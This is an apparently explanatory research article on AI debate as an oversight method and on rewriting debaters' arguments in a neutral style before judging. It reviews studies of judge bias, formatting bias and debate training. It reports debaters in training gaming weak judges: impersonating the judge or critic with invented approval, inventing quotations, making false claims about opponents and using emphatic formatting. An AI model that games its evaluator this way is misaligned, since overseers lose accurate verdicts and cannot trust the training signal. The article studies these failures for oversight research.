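# Rewriting AI Debaters' Arguments in a Neutral House Style Before Judging

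## How a rewriting step fits into an AI debate

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not reliably answer alone. Two models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. Researchers value the verdict mostly as a training signal. The developer rewards the debater that the judge picks, and over many debates these rewards shape how the models behave.

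Judges respond to an argument's style as well as its content, so one proposed safeguard puts a third model, the paraphraser, between the debaters and the judge. The paraphraser rewrites each turn (one debater's contribution in one round) in the same neutral style, and the judge reads only the rewritten version.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game, which is zero-sum. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.

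The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Its example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the claim on which the debate ends, rather than survey every destination. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a debater who lies gives the opponent an easy win, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

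In their own experiment, two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which had to decide between their two labels. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, and because they used no language, tone could not affect the result. Results from debates in words vary. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judging debates between human debaters reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% when a single human adviser argued for one answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that reading a debate between two AI models raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With weaker models as judges,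 the effect ranged from significant gains to losses.

The debate format Carro and colleagues used gives a fair idea of where a paraphraser would fit. Two debaters each wrote three turns of at most 100 words. In each round they wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds. A paraphraser would therefore have six short texts to rewrite per debate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate. One copy of the model solved a mathematics problem, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model with fixed weights judged between them. They sampled the judge eight times and rewarded the solver with the fraction $r$ of votes it received and the critic with $1-r$, before any penalties for length or format. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer than in training without a critic, although the critic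 learned some crude ways of sounding convincing.

The claim about lies can fail in two ways. First, an argument can be obfuscated, meaning that it contains a flaw neither debater can find with the computing power available, so a false conclusion goes unrefuted. Second, the judge can make mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, lists what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, and the blog version from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes the judge's competence among the conditions. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions, will not. Rewriting is aimed at part of this second problem. It does nothing about obfuscated arguments, since a proof with a buried flaw is just as hard to refute in plain prose.

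### Winning on presentation

An argument wins on presentation when the judge would have decided differently if the same claims, evidence and reasoning had been worded differently. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and hoped that being convincing would come to mean producing subtle arguments and counterpoints "rather than misleading salesmanship".

The line between style and content is harder to draw in practice than in the definition. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models of varying skill argue both sides of 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had split, and measured how much a model judge's decision depended on which advocate it read. They write that a judge must be open to persuasion but should not decide on the advocates' skill in place of the merits. But a skilled advocate also finds better arguments,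 so some of the advantage is content, and a paraphraser that removed it would do harm.

How much presentation can matter also depends on the question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of solving a system of equations, where the judge can easily tell who won, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. A neutral style helps little with such questions, and helps more when the judge cannot check the answer and has to rely on impressions.

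### The rewriting step, in order

1. The debater writes its turn.
2. Software finds the protected spans, meaning text such as formulas and quotations that must come through unchanged, and swaps each for a placeholder.
3. The paraphraser rewrites everything else under the house style, a fixed set of rules on tone, length, format and wording that applies equally to both sides.
4. Software puts the protected spans back, and a check compares the rewrite with the original for changes of meaning.
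5. The judge reads the rewrite and never sees the original.

A house style might require short declarative sentences and forbid bold type, capitals for emphasis and remarks about the opponent's character. The developers need a trusted paraphraser, meaning one they are confident is not trying to mislead them. A trusted paraphraser can still make mistakes, so its rewrites must be checked for accuracy. The developers also need a rule for turns that fail the check, and the obvious one is to paraphrase them again. Sending the judge the original instead would give debaters a reason to write turns that are hard to paraphrase.

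*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) already used parts of this setup. Debaters reasoned in a private section that the judge never read, and on reading-comprehension questions a tool verified that each passage a debater quoted was in the source article. Protecting a span, by contrast, only keeps a quotation unchanged on its way to the judge, even if the debater invented it.

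The change to the debate fits in a short formula. Let $a$ be a turn, $J$ the judge's scoring of it and $P$ the paraphraser. Ordinarily the judge's score is $J(a)$. With the rewriting step it is

$$J(P(a)).$$

For a question $q$ and $n$ rounds between debaters $a$ and $b$, the judge decides on $J(q, P(a_1), P(b_1), \dots, P(a_n), P(b_n))$.

Suppose two turns, $a$ and $a'$, make the same argument in different words. If $P(a) = P(a')$, then $J(P(a)) = J(P(a'))$ apart from random variation in the judge, however biased the judge is. The idea is appealing because in that case the judge never sees the differences in wording that would trigger its bias, even though the bias remains.

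A real paraphraser can fall short of this ideal in two ways. It may rewrite $a$ and $a'$ as different texts, which preserves some of the style, or it may rewrite two turns with different content as the same text, which loses part of an argument. Reducing one error can increase the other. For example, a paraphraser that returned the same stock sentence for every turn would remove all the style, but it would also remove all the content the judge needs.

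### A worked example

Suppose the question is why a bridge collapsed. One debater blames corrosion and the other an overloaded truck. The first debater writes this invented turn:

> It is absolutely undeniable that corrosion brought this bridge down. The inspector wrote that "the north hanger shows deep pitting along its full length," and the survey put the loss of steel at 40 percent. A hanger that thin would probably fail under ordinary traffic. I grant that an overloaded truck crossed that morning. But trucks just as heavy had crossed every week for years, and the bridge held. The load had not changed. The steel had.

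A good rewrite might read:

> Corrosion caused the bridge to collapse. The inspector wrote that "the north hanger shows deep pitting along its full length," and according to the survey, it had lost 40 percent of its steel. A hanger that thin would probably fail under ordinary traffic. This side accepts that an overloaded truck crossed that morning. However, equally heavy trucks had crossed every week for years without a collapse, before the steel had thinned this much.

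And a bad one:

> Corrosion caused the bridge to collapse. The inspector found severe pitting on the north hanger, and the survey recorded a steel loss of about 40 percent. A hanger in that condition would fail under ordinary traffic. An overloaded truck may have crossed that morning, but equally heavy trucks had crossed for years without incident, so the load played no part.

Both rewrites are calm and fluent, and a reader who saw only the second would have no reason to distrust it. But the second rewrite paraphrases the quotation, replaces "deep" with "severe", and no longer describes the pitting as running along the full length of the hanger. It also adds "about" to the number, turns the concession into a possibility, and ends with a conclusion that the debater never drew.

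Dropping "probably" may be the most damaging change. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. Without the word, the bad rewrite exposes its claim about the hanger's strength to an attack that the original turn avoided.

Even the good rewrite makes the claim a little weaker. "Absolutely undeniable" is heated language, but it also expresses complete certainty, and an opponent could fairly have held the debater to that. Dropping the phrase leaves a flat assertion. The house style needs a rule for whether such phrases count as tone or content.

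### Design choices

A paraphraser gives every debate two transcripts, and the designer must choose which one the opponent reads. An opponent who reads the originals answers what the debater actually wrote, which may confuse a judge who has read only the rewrites. If the debater called it "absolutely undeniable" that corrosion caused the collapse, and the rewrite keeps only the claim that corrosion caused it, an attack on "absolutely undeniable" will make no sense to the judge. The judge also cannot tell an invented quotation from a real one, since even a real one may not match the rewrite. This matters because the critic routinely invented direct quotations when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their 2026 training runs.

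If the opponent reads the rewrites, the debaters and the judge all work from the same text, but the debaters may end up arguing over the paraphraser's mistakes. In the bridge debate, the opponent would attack the paraphraser's claim that the hanger "would fail", and the first debater would have to defend or disown it. Such errors can build up over several rounds. A designer could let debaters see their own rewritten turns and object before the judge reads them. This would catch mistakes but would also give debaters back some influence over the wording.

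Giving the judge access to the originals raises a similar problem. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) includes an interactive form of debate in which the judge may ask clarifying questions after each round, and the judge could use one to request the original wording. This would help when a rewrite is garbled or the dispute depends on an exact phrase. But the judge would then be scoring the rewrite and the original together, $J(P(a), a)$, and would see whatever the paraphraser had removed. Debaters in training might also learn to write turns that prompt the request. Releasing only one disputed sentence at a time would limit the exposure.

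The effect of the rewriting step depends on whether it runs in training or only in evaluation. In evaluation, it filters the prose of debaters whose habits are already fixed. In training, the reward becomes $J(P(a))$, so the debater has less incentive to learn emphatic phrases that rewriting always removes. But training also rewards any wording that produces a favourable rewrite, which gives the debater an incentive to exploit the paraphraser. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that their team keeps only the first debater's opening answer at deployment. Users would read that answer in the model's original wording unless the developer rewrote it too.

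The last choice is how much to rewrite. A light edit strips bold type, capitals and headings but leaves the wording unchanged. Even this removes formatting that can affect model judges' choices. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with and without markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold text. Human annotators preferred the marked-up version 57% of the time, and four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The paper recommends either normalising the formatting before judging or telling judges to disregard it. A light edit would still leave the phrase "absolutely undeniable" in place.

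Full paraphrase changes the wording itself, but carries the risks shown by the bad rewrite. Reducing the turn to a list of claims goes further. The bridge turn would become five or six numbered statements, with almost no room for rhetoric. Unless the list also records how the claims relate to each other, the judge loses the contrast, marked by "but", between years of heavy trucks and the one that crossed that morning, and so misses the point of the concession.

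Any of these needs a separate rule for length. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit on the critic, the critic's turns grew until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. A paraphraser that keeps every claim will keep a long turn long, so the word limit has to apply to the debater as well as the rewrite.

Instead of using a paraphraser, a developer could make debaters write in a plain format. Kenton and colleagues tried something close to this in training without a critic, by prompting the solver to set out its work in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version and then fell quickly. They speculate that the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. A separate paraphraser would at least let the debater write as it likes.

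### The state of direct testing

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that passes both debaters' turns through a separate paraphraser and measures the judge's accuracy. The closest results come from outside debate, and each is missing an essential element.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) used an arrangement that would suit a debate, in which a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the answers of both models in a pair into one shared style. The paper studied self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. On its measure, the bias of a large Qwen judge fell from 2.0% to 1.2% with a humorous style and to 1.4% with an "attractive" one. For a smaller Qwen judge, it fell from 8.4% to 5.9% and 7.2% respectively. A shared style therefore reduced bias somewhat, even when it was far from neutral. But the answers did not respond to each other, as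 debaters' arguments do, and the paper measured bias, which can fall without the judge being right more often.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) does measure whether the judge was right. It rewrote 72 students' mathematics answers in a standard format, keeping the logic intact, after a model judge had given them grades that were far off. The judge's grades were still far off for 88.9% of the rewritten answers. The answers were chosen because the judge had failed on them, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary cases. It does suggest that when a judge cannot follow the reasoning, cleaner prose will seldom correct the verdict.

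*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the fullest test of a neutral house style. It used consumer complaints about US financial firms. Models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different age, education, income and location. GPT-4o-mini then put 18,000 of these versions into one plain, polite, chronological style, under instructions to preserve every fact and the strength of every claim. Two systems decided what remedy each complaint deserved.

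When GPT-4o-mini made the decision, the gap between college-educated and high-school styles shrank by 94%, and the gap between high and low social status by 87%. Its response to real changes in the facts was almost unchanged. With the other system, Jev, which returns probabilities over the possible remedies, the gaps by age and education reversed direction but stayed about the same size. Neither system became detectably more consistent across versions of the same complaint. Priest attributes this to the standardising rewrite being itself another paraphrase, whose incidental wording still affects the decision. In the formula, $P(a)$ and $P(a')$ were still different texts, and the difference still affected $J$.

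These findings may not carry over to debate. A complaint has one author and no opponent, Priest's data contain no correct answers, and nobody had trained the writers to get past the paraphraser. The favourable result also came when one model did both the rewriting and the deciding. A debate would use a separate paraphraser, as in the Jev comparison, where the gaps reversed. Two deciding systems are too few to show whether the separation caused the reversal.

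## The case for rewriting what debaters write

In the decisions about consumer complaints, Priest found that writing like an older, better-educated or richer person changed how often complainants were awarded money by at most half a percentage point. Changing the relevant facts had an effect 49 to 387 times as large. If debaters wrote like those complainants, a paraphraser would hardly be worth using.

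But nobody had rewarded the complainants for swaying the decision, whereas training rewards debaters for doing so and reinforces whatever they wrote when they won. The case for a paraphraser rests on this difference, because if the judge has even a slight weakness for confident prose, a debater can learn to exploit it.

### Why training finds style

Suppose the judge's score depends on the quality of the argument, $c$, and on how impressive the wording is, $s$. Training pushes the debater to raise $J(c, s)$ by whichever route is easier. An ideal paraphraser would give every turn the same style, $s_0$, so the judge's score would become $J(c, s_0)$. Then

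$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\, J(c, s_0) = 0,$$

and more impressive wording would earn the debater nothing. The only way left to raise the score would be to improve the argument. A real paraphraser lets some style through, so it would shrink the reward for style rather than abolish it. Some pressure to persuade is also useful, since there is evidence that more persuasive debaters can help judges reach the truth.

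Debaters can probably learn to win through style more easily than through substance. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of their mathematics problems, they found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more readily than learning to solve them. They attribute this to the fact that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a debater that learns to sway the judge with confident prose on a geometry problem can do the same on an algebra problem.

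They also found that honest persuasion is slow to learn. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but it made little progress in another experiment where they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. If so, it may still be easier for a debater with the correct answer to exploit the judge's weaknesses than to explain that answer.

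### The DeepMind training runs

The most direct evidence of what debaters learn under this pressure comes from the same study, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge alone solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

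In the single-player baseline, the judge saw only the solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate it also saw a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The researchers had correct answers for every problem but used them only to measure the results. They also trained a comparison model with an automatic answer checker in place of the judge, to estimate the best accuracy they could hope for.

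| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer checker. The gain of two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, after the peak, baseline accuracy fell as training went on while debate accuracy held steady. This matters because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

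To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(v, t)}{\sigma_v\, \sigma_t}$$

Here $v$ is 1 when the judge accepts a solution and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is 1 when the solution's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The score is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling score as the sign of reward hacking, which means learning to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. The score fell steadily in the baseline, even as the judge gave more reward, but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

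No run included a paraphraser, so these results support debate itself. A critic with a word limit already protected this judge fairly well. The argument for rewriting comes from the text the models produced during these runs.

### What the debaters learned to write

In the baseline, the solver learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare some problems flawed. It also learned to impersonate the judge or the absent critic. This behaviour appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

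In one published transcript, the problem concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive at any point in the afternoon. The judge accepted the solver's answer, which was filled with invented approval such as "Bob can't find flaws", although the critic, Bob, took no part in the baseline.

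A paraphraser could have deleted the invented approval, but the bad assumption would have remained. The judge's explanation repeats the solver's faulty count and never mentions the approval, so we can't tell from the transcript whether the count or the approval persuaded the judge.

The solver did not develop these habits in debate, though it still took shortcuts. The critic developed other habits. Against the standard judge, it learned to point out steps the solver really had skipped and to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game.

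The debaters behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and added bold type and capitals. When the solver could reply, it also used bold type and capitals, and accused the critic in return.

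The table sorts these behaviours by how a faithful paraphraser would probably handle them. The sorting is a prediction, since nobody has run these transcripts through a paraphraser.

| Behaviour | Where it appeared | Would a faithful rewrite remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type and capitals | Critic with 150 words; both debaters with the weakened judge | Yes |
| Emphatic or authoritative tone | Solver in the baseline; critic with 150 words | Yes, although the claim itself remains |
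| Impersonating the judge or opponent | Solver in the baseline | Yes, if the house style lets debaters speak only for themselves |
| Excessive length | Critic without a word limit | Partly: it can cut repetition but must keep each separate point |
| Accusations | Solver's reply, with the weakened judge | Partly: it can drop an insult but must keep a charge of misquotation |
| Invented quotations | Critic with the weakened judge | No: a protected span would preserve them exactly |
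| False claims about the opponent's reading | Critic with the weakened judge | No |
| Quibbles and spurious objections | Critic with either judge | No |
| Unjustified shortcuts | Solver in the baseline and in debate | No |

The most harmful behaviours are mostly in the lower half of the table, and some of them depend little on style. In one transcript, the solver correctly found both solutions to a problem about logarithms, and the critic wrongly claimed, in fairly plain prose, that the solver had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. If the critic had fooled the judge, rewriting the critic's turn would have made no difference.

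Defenders of the paraphraser can reply that the opponent in a debate can already challenge false claims, so the paraphraser only needs to deal with style. If one solver invents a quotation, the other can give the real words. But it can't refute capital letters, because they contain no claim, so it has an incentive to use them too.

The runs with the weakened judge somewhat support this view. Adding the solver's reply kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer and brought the solver's accuracy close to the level reached in debate with the standard judge. In one transcript, the critic urged the judge to look carefully at a calculation without naming any error in it, and the solver's reply explained why the calculation was right. But the replies also contained bold type, capitals and accusations, so the gain may have come partly from the solver matching the critic's tone. A paraphraser would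 help to separate the effect of the replies' content from the effect of their tone.

### How strongly judges respond to formatting

Kenton and colleagues did not measure how many of the judge's mistakes were due to presentation. *Judging the Judges* comes closer to isolating this effect, because the answers in each pair differed only in their markdown and the judges saw each pair in both orders. It measures style bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge with no preference scores 0 and one that always picks markdown scores 1.

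| Judge | Style bias, all topics | Style bias, mathematics and reasoning | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs also shown to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | 53% |
| Two human annotators | – | – | 57% |

By comparison, the order in which the answers appeared hardly mattered, and no judge's position bias exceeded 0.04. Formatting had its strongest effect on technical questions, where three of the five judges chose markdown almost every time. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, so part of this preference could be reasonable. The human comparison is small, and the two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The experiments date from spring 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

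A preference between equally good answers does no harm, but the same preference leads to a wrong verdict when the worse answer is better presented, and a debater in training has a strong incentive to present it that way. The same paper tested the judges on LLMBar, a set of paired answers in which the worse one has superficial appeal. With a basic prompt, the judges agreed with the correct label between 66.5% and 83.5% of the time. That appeal can come from content as well as style, so a paraphraser would correct only some of these errors.

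The paper compared nine ways of running a judge, and none of them reliably removed the style bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most, lowering the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A combined method, which added a scoring rubric and judged each pair in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5%. Claude's style bias also rose slightly, to 0.73, so a judge can improve overall and still be just as easy to sway with formatting.

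The paper bases its advice to normalise formatting, or to tell judges to disregard it, on the size of the bias. None of the nine methods did either, so neither remedy was tested. The advice also covers much less than a full paraphrase would, since the experiment compared markdown with plain prose and did not vary confidence, register or tone. Full paraphrase might also keep judges that favour their own text from knowing which model wrote a turn.

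### Why instructions may not be enough

Telling the judge to disregard style takes much less compute than rewriting every turn, but a similar instruction was not sufficient for Kenton and colleagues. They told the judge to "Ignore persuasive language" and warned it that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. The solver in the baseline still learned to exploit the judge, as did the critic when the judge was weaker. The researchers did no run without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat.

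Instructing the debaters did not work either. The default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely did by the end. A different prompt, asking for the strongest possible case against the solution, led to the same behaviour. The reward overrode the prompt, and it would probably also override an instruction to write plainly if emphatic writing won more votes.

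A paraphraser is harder to override because it is separate from the model being trained. It receives no reward when either side wins, and the debate does not update its weights. It also adds only a moderate amount of computation. In the DeepMind setup, rewriting a solution and a critique once each would add two model calls to the judge's eight, not counting any checks.

Independence has limits, however. In their blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. A fixed judge behind a fixed paraphraser is still a fixed source of reward. The paraphraser would remove some of the easiest ways of winning, and the debater would then look for others. The hope is that what remains is mostly claims an opponent can check.

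### Word limits as a rival restriction

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. Two months later, Carro and colleagues still call preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge. The restriction that worked in the DeepMind runs was a word limit, without which the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers stated the limit in the prompt and enforced it with a penalty that grew with each excess word.

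A word limit has advantages over a paraphraser. It needs no second model, it cannot distort what a debater wrote, and anyone can check it by counting. Some good criticism also fits within it. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the solver found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a certain value could be reached. The critic briefly explained that it could not, and the judge rightly rejected the solution.

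The limit hurts arguments that need more space. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even when a fuller explanation might help the judge. A judge that isn't told about such an error may reward the flawed solution. Because the limit restricts only the length of the text, it shortens careful explanations as well as rants. The researchers want less restrictive rules, and in their blog post they suggest changing the debate protocol or the judge's instructions.

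A paraphraser is one such change to the protocol. Bold type and emphatic language became more prominent when the critic had 150 words, which suggests that looser limits leave more room for such style. If a paraphraser removed it, developers might be able to allow 300 words without the critic dominating the debate. This would help less if more of the unrestricted critic's advantage came from length, because a faithful rewrite would mostly preserve length. *Judging the Judges* found that two larger Gemini models tended to choose an expanded answer even when the expansion added no facts.

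The developer could give the paraphraser a word limit, so that the critic writes 300 words and the judge reads 100. That would stop the critic from winning by length alone, but the judge would then see only the points the paraphraser kept.

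## The case for leaving debaters' words alone

A paraphraser that chooses which points the judge reads has a lot of influence over the verdict. There are four main arguments against giving it that influence, and supporters of rewriting have a reply to each.

### The opponent as the remedy for rhetoric

Debaters already have a reason to expose their opponents' empty rhetoric. If one debater calls it "undeniable" that corrosion destroyed a bridge but offers no evidence, the other can point this out. On this view, a paraphraser is unnecessary and may do harm by making good arguments less persuasive.

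Two studies from 2024 seem to support leaving debaters' words alone. In one, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than the opponent. When a single adviser argued for one answer and nobody argued for the other, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate.

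*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found something similar after training a small Llama model to win debates about the same kind of stories. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Training single advisers to persuade the same judge did not improve its accuracy. These advisers also quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches were repeated from their first.

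However, the debaters' replies to each other don't seem to have helped the judge much. When Arnesen and colleagues showed it speeches from two advisers who had not seen each other's arguments, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-round debates. Most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers together, so these experiments give little support to the idea that opponents neutralise rhetoric by answering it.

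Later work has also cast doubt on the link between persuasiveness and truth. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, logic and formal proof, and 50 critiques of each solution. On the coding problems, picking the solutions that a weak judge liked best produced more wins but fewer correct answers. Adding a critique largely fixed this. Picking the most convincing critiques as well made no clear difference, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The critic that won by length in the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues is further evidence that the link is weak.

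A supporter of rewriting can add that the 2024 debaters persuaded partly by quoting, and a paraphraser would leave quotations unchanged. Neither study separated the effect of good evidence from that of good wording, so the wording may have contributed nothing to the gains. Khan and colleagues also capped the length of the debates rather than leaving everything to the opponent, and they verified quotations with a tool because a debater could otherwise invent a story to suit its answer. These points answer the objection that rewriting would remove what made those debates work, but they do not show that rewriting would have improved them.

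### Obstacles other than style

Style may also cause only a small share of judges' mistakes. If so, even a perfect paraphraser would change few verdicts.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues studied a different obstacle, the judge's existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing claims, and each judge chose between the claims before and after reading the debate. About half the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

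The study included 507 people, each of whom judged either one debate or one session with a single adviser. Debate without a paraphraser raised judges' accuracy by about 16 percentage points, whereas a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

The researchers wrote the general belief into the model judges' prompt. The table shows three of the five commercial models they tested this way.

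| Judge | Accuracy of all judges, before and after debate | Accuracy of judges given a false belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% → 60.1% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself most often, but when given a false belief it still got about four in five questions wrong. GPT-4o's overall accuracy also improved significantly, from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's barely changed. Paraphrasing the arguments would not have changed the beliefs in the prompt.

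These figures are weaker evidence about style than they seem. Carro and colleagues did not vary the style of the debates, so they could not measure how many mistakes it caused. They also told the judges to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds only for sufficiently strong reasons, which may explain some of the judges' stubbornness. Nobody had trained the debaters to win, and a supporter of rewriting would expect style to become a serious problem when debaters have that training.

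One result is consistent with the opposite conclusion. The small model Gemma-3-4B, when assigned no belief, fell from 72.3% accuracy to 47.5% after reading the debates. Persuasive wording may have led it to abandon correct answers, or it may have been unable to follow the arguments.

A developer who uses human judges might still do better to spend the money on more judges. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. The same method produced no significant gain with model judges.

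Another obstacle is that the judge may not check what it reads. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic then chose whether to agree or disagree with it. The study compared this with a version in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

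The critic helped by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two. One of the three gains shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

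In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. Neither was true in the two pairings that failed. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed from one of these, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but neither condition is obviously related to style.

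*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post about the same experiments, gives two examples that show the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number $s$. The proposer's code tested only whether $s$ was less than $n$. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, since the root's subtree contains all $n$ nodes and each of the other $n-1$ subtrees contains at least one. The judge tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, saw that the sum could not be lower than 5, and rejected a solution it had accepted without the critic.

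In the second example, the critic correctly objected that the code failed when $n=0$. The judge wrote out a table of checks with a special rule for $n=0$ that was not in the code, then dismissed the objection with high confidence. The objection was already specific, so plainer prose could hardly have made it easier to check.

A supporter of rewriting could answer that tone may affect whether a judge checks a claim or trusts it. In the June 2026 update of the post, which added mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often adopt the critic's verdict. In one pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that gap may arise because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But if judges do defer to critics, an authoritative tone could make them defer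 more, and a plain rewrite might encourage them to check, though nobody has tested this.

The experiments also gave critics little reason to use style to persuade, since they could agree with the proposer and were not trained to win. One commenter on the post objected that this was not really adversarial debate. If the first critique provides nearly all the benefit in practice, rewriting also takes less work, because the paraphraser only has to rewrite a solution and one critique.

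### Evasion and ambiguity

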